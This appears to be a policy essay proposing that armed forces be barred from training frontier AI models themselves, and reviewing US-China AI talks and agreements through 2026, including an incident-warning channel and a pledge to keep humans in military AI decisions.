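A leading military is very unlikely to give up frontier AI. The Pentagon wants an "AI-first fighting force", and the PLA has sought AI for every domain of warfare. A country that gave up frontier models while its rival secretly kept them could lose a war, so a pledge to keep them out of military hands altogether is probably hopeless.

A narrower limit has a better chance. Armed forces could buy finished models from companies but not direct their training or train frontier models themselves. They would give up much less this way, because companies already make the best models known. The rival would gain something too, because a military that always started with a publicly available model would find it harder to build a secret lead.

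Governments would need to define this limit carefully, because some current practices come close to crossing it. Under the 2025 contracts, the Pentagon can influence what companies develop through its briefings, and by September 2026 it was starting to use frontier models tuned for military work. One rule could let armed forces adapt a model using no more than perhaps 1% of the computation that went into training it. That would probably be enough to teach the model to interpret satellite images, but far too little to train a successor from scratch. Another rule could forbid companies from giving the military a model long before its public release.

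A promise of civilian control would need an exception for safety tests. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) notes that part of the US Energy Department has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a Top Secret environment since April 2024. Such tests make frontier models safer, but Beijing would have to trust that the department was only testing the models.

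Chips would be a harder problem. An army that runs frontier models for many thousands of people needs a large classified data center, and it could often use the same chips for training. Inspectors could look for the fast connections between chips that large training runs usually need, but few armies would let foreign inspectors into a building where they plan operations.

Neither government is known to have crossed this narrower line. That makes a pledge not to cross it easier to accept but less informative, so it would be more useful as a commitment than as a signal. American civilians lost control of nuclear weapons through a series of small decisions, none of which clearly broke a promise to the Soviet Union. With a published limit on military training, a rival would at least know what counted as a violation.

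### What the two governments have discussed

The United States and China have not publicly come close to such a pledge. At their May 2026 summit in Beijing, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI (Zhu 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). China announced the agreement as a formal result of the summit, but the United States had issued no matching statement when Asia Society published its analysis in June.

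The United States and China had tried talking about AI before. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recounts that a May 2024 meeting in Geneva focused on military uses of AI, but that the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue under the next American president.

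The new dialogue began in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reported beforehand that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side. It quoted Paul Triolo, a consultant, who expected the two sides to try to agree on basic terms, such as what a frontier model is. Even that could be difficult, because the June executive order classifies the American test for a "covered frontier model".

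That month the governments also proposed a system for warning each other about AI incidents that threaten national security (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). When Xi visited Washington a few days later, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold another round of the dialogue in November (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, though *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs.

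Bessent said in November that the United States and China had launched a new AI dialogue (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026), but there is little public information about what it covered. Later that month, after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

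Military uses of AI are therefore on the agenda, but there is no public sign that developers' ties to the military are. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describe the dialogue only as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. The Shenzhen understanding covers who approves an attack but not who builds the AI, so a general could approve every strike, as required, while using a model from a secret military laboratory.

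The choice of negotiators also makes an agreement on military ties less likely. Asia Society points out that China's commerce and foreign ministries can take part in talks but can't direct the PLA or the security services. In the US, the government's main center for testing frontier models has no power over their release. In April 2026, the White House removed the center's new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. A pledge on classified training would have to involve the Pentagon, the PLA, and people who understand how developers train models.

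A modest agreement seems more realistic. The newsletter aisafetychina quotes a Chinese expert who calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and prefers narrow topics, such as shared terms and joint exercises. The new incident channel might eventually help ease suspicions about secret programs if either government used it to ask about an unexplained data center before assuming the worst. Asia Society expects even limited technical exchanges and confidence-building measures to take at least one to two years.
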